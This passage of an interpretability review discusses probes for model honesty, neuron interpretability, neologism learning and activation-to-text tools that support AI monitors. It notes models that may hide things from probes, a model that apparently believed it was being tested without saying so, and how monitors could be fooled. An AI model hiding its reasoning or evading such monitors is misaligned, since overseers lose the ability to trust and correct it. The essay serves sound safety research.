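Jayabahu's experiments show that a score below chance doesn't establish that the models had learned to hide something, because a probe trained only on honest conversations may have learned the expected answer instead of the true one. Jayabahu didn't reproduce the earlier result, so both explanations remain possible.

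*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points to a less dramatic failure. It compares a frozen probe, which stays the same while the model changes, with a probe refitted to the trained model. The table groups 13 of the paper's training runs by the model's final honesty score.

| Runs | Refitted probe, accuracy (%) | Frozen probe, accuracy (%) | Frozen probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six runs with an honesty score of 0 | 97.5–97.9 | 50.8–69.2 | 0.916–0.987 |
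| Seven runs with scores from 35 to 99 | 97.9–99.6 | 87.1–99.6 | 0.998–1.000 |

In the first group, the frozen probe still ranked cases well but often put them on the wrong side of its cut-off. Suppose positive cases score 2 and negative cases −2, with a cut-off of 0. If training adds 5 to every score, they become 7 and 3. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUROC is 1.0, but the probe now classifies every case as positive, and its accuracy falls to 50% if the two kinds are equally common. A company could fix this by moving the cut-off if it had new examples with reliable labels.

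Refitting probes can also create problems. Jayabahu tested one version of Llama, varying only the instruction about deceiving rivals. Probes refitted to each of 14 instructions had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Someone who saw only the refitted probes' scores might have concluded that some instructions reversed how the model represented the truth, when the change was in the probes.

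A frozen probe can fail because the model has changed, and a refitted probe can fail because its training examples are no longer enough to define the category. Syntax researchers can tell which has happened by checking sentences with known answers. Researchers studying deception would need new cases in which they knew what the model believed.

Some evidence suggests that later training changes a model less than one might fear. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the originals and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. So if a probe stops detecting a category after training, that is poor evidence that the category has gone.

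### Will larger models be easier to read?

One reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed. According to this hypothesis, very different learners will arrive at many of the same concepts, because some summaries of the world are useful to almost anyone who has to predict it. For example, a learner can predict the pressure of a gas from a few quantities, such as its temperature and volume, without tracking each molecule. A person, an alien and a neural network would therefore all benefit from discovering temperature. If harm is a summary of this kind, models should represent it more clearly as they get better at prediction.

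Some evidence fits the hypothesis. Researchers have found similar features in image models with different designs and training data, and language models reuse features for grammatical number across languages. But the argument is stronger for some value concepts than for others. Injuries have similar consequences almost everywhere, such as pain, lost work and visits to a doctor. The consequences of invalid consent depend much more on local law and custom, so there may be several useful summaries of it.

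Late in 2026, optimists gained evidence from individual neurons. Many researchers had given up trying to interpret single neurons because the same neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons mixes unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to undo this mixing.

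Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. The last layer of that image model had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with its size and training data unchanged, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them. He and his colleagues at Goodfire also studied the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". They estimate that about 90% of these poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the exact figures depend on the choice of thresholds.

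He explains many of the apparently unrelated jobs a neuron does by how it develops during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its jobs had nothing in common.

Two studies in November used other methods. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons distinguished passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in texts about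 who wrote a certain Gospel and in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, so its contribution is the same even though the texts seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The evidence on model size is less encouraging. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear function, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for a single token. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows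 how far the results apply to those companies' unpublished model designs.

An interpretable neuron also needn't match a theorist's category. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and could interpret them all. In the smaller models, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If harm works the same way, a larger model may have clear neurons for poisoning, blackmail and fraud but none for harm in general. That model would be easier to interpret but would do worse on the test of unity.

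Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. Instead of training a probe, they chose neurons by looking at which passages activated them and how they contributed to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So far, clean neurons have been useful for finding harm without labels, but the results don't show that models contain a single concept of harm.

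### New words for machine concepts

John Hewitt, who helped invent control tasks and the structural probe, now doubts that human categories are the right things to look for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. When researchers call something in a network a "sentiment neuron", the familiar word encourages them to assume that it matches what people mean by sentiment, whereas a new name would remind them that it probably doesn't.

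*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post summarising Hewitt's recent work, says that explaining models through human concepts will become less likely to succeed as models advance. A model that imitates people can be expected to learn their concepts, but one that surpasses them may rely on patterns nobody has noticed. Earlier work extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so such concepts can exist and people can sometimes learn them.

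Their remedy is a neologism, a new word that a person can use in a prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Add a word to the model's vocabulary and give it a starting vector, perhaps copied from an unrelated word.
2. Put the word into prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", each paired with one response that shows the desired concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust only the new word's vector to make the desired responses more likely, leaving the rest of the model alone.

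The model behaves exactly as before whenever the trained word is absent. In one test, Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9. It chose 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses would include the right number only about 20% of the time on average, while ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. Adding a word trained to encourage variety made Gemma's guesses much more likely to include the right number.

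They also trained a word on responses that Gemma itself had rated highly. When asked for an "extremely" good answer in this new sense, Gemma wrote responses that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for an answer that was "extremely not" good, a phrase it had never trained on, it averaged 3.2 and, in one example, refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. The refusal hints at what Gemma rates poorly, since refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses.

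Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a model what its new words meant. They replaced each new word in the prompt with the model's own explanation and measured how much of the effect remained:

gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

For flattery, ordinary answers scored 1.6 out of 10 and the training examples scored 8.5, so an answer that scored 5.05 would close half the gap. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4B.

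| Intended effect | New word (%) | Long description in English (%) | First synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

Some synonyms made little sense to a person. One was "lack", which the researchers call a machine-only synonym. In an early experiment, Gemma generated it as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained Gemini on the new word.

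These results support the premise better than the conclusion. The long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and they used ordinary English. Hewitt and his co-authors accept that a long description may be possible for any concept, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to combine with other words. That is a good reason to want new words, but it is a weaker claim than the one in their title. Another model, Gemini, wrote the final descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. Gemini may sometimes have copied a visible habit, such as frequent use of "like", instead of reporting what Gemma had explained.

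Most of the new words also began with categories that people had chosen. Training a word on flattering answers shows that a vector can make Gemma give flattering answers, but not that Gemma already had a concept with the same boundaries as the human category. Similarly, adding a refusal direction didn't show what the model represented as harmful. The words for Gemma's own ratings come closer to a machine concept, although researchers still chose to ask about quality.

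The research on syntax partly supports the sceptics. Models represented fillers that refer to people differently from those that refer to things, which the theory hadn't predicted, and the heads that handled filler–gap sentences also helped with agreement. But researchers still described both findings in existing words, by starting with a human category and testing where it failed. Researchers used the same approach to discover that harmfulness and refusal are separate.

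### Translating activations into text

Other researchers have put off the question of which concepts models have and concentrated on tools that help now. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described such a change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work and now favours work likely to improve safety within about 6 to 18 months.

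The shift is partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so monitors that read only its text may miss more. Lindsey reports that tools which translate activations into text are proving workable and already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

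activation h → description → reconstructed activation ĥ

Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h. If "a doctor is misleading a patient" allows a closer reconstruction than "a doctor is talking to a patient", the verbalizer will learn to prefer the first description, even though nobody gave it a list of categories that included deception.

The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked these cases with other methods. A probe for deception would have helped little here, because someone has to think of a category before training a probe for it.

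*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, cautions that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer one reads. It also warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would teach it to satisfy the reader. But researchers have edited descriptions and seen the model's output change accordingly, which is causal evidence in those cases.

The objection to powerful probes also applies to verbalizers. A verbalizer is a whole language model, far more capable than the probes that memorised random labels for ELMo. If an activation preserves the events of a story, the verbalizer may infer that a character is lying even if the original model never did. Researchers could check for this by giving another copy of the verbalizer only the story and seeing what the activation adds. A simpler tool would be less able to make such inferences. Ayonrinde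 and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present one such tool, the J++ lens, as an improved way to read out concepts from a model's middle layers. It uses a single linear map at each layer.

Machine-only synonyms are a further risk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful. Only the reconstructor has to be able to use them, and it started as a copy of the same model. If Gemma and Gemini can both treat "lack" as a synonym for "brief", a verbalizer and a reconstructor could come to share a use of "harm" or "consent" that a human reader would misunderstand.

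Activation-to-text tools therefore let researchers search without choosing categories first, but researchers still have to check the categories afterwards. The pairs of consent stories with identical words would be a suitable test. A researcher could ask a tool to describe both versions, without mentioning consent, and see whether the descriptions differ on whether consent was given.
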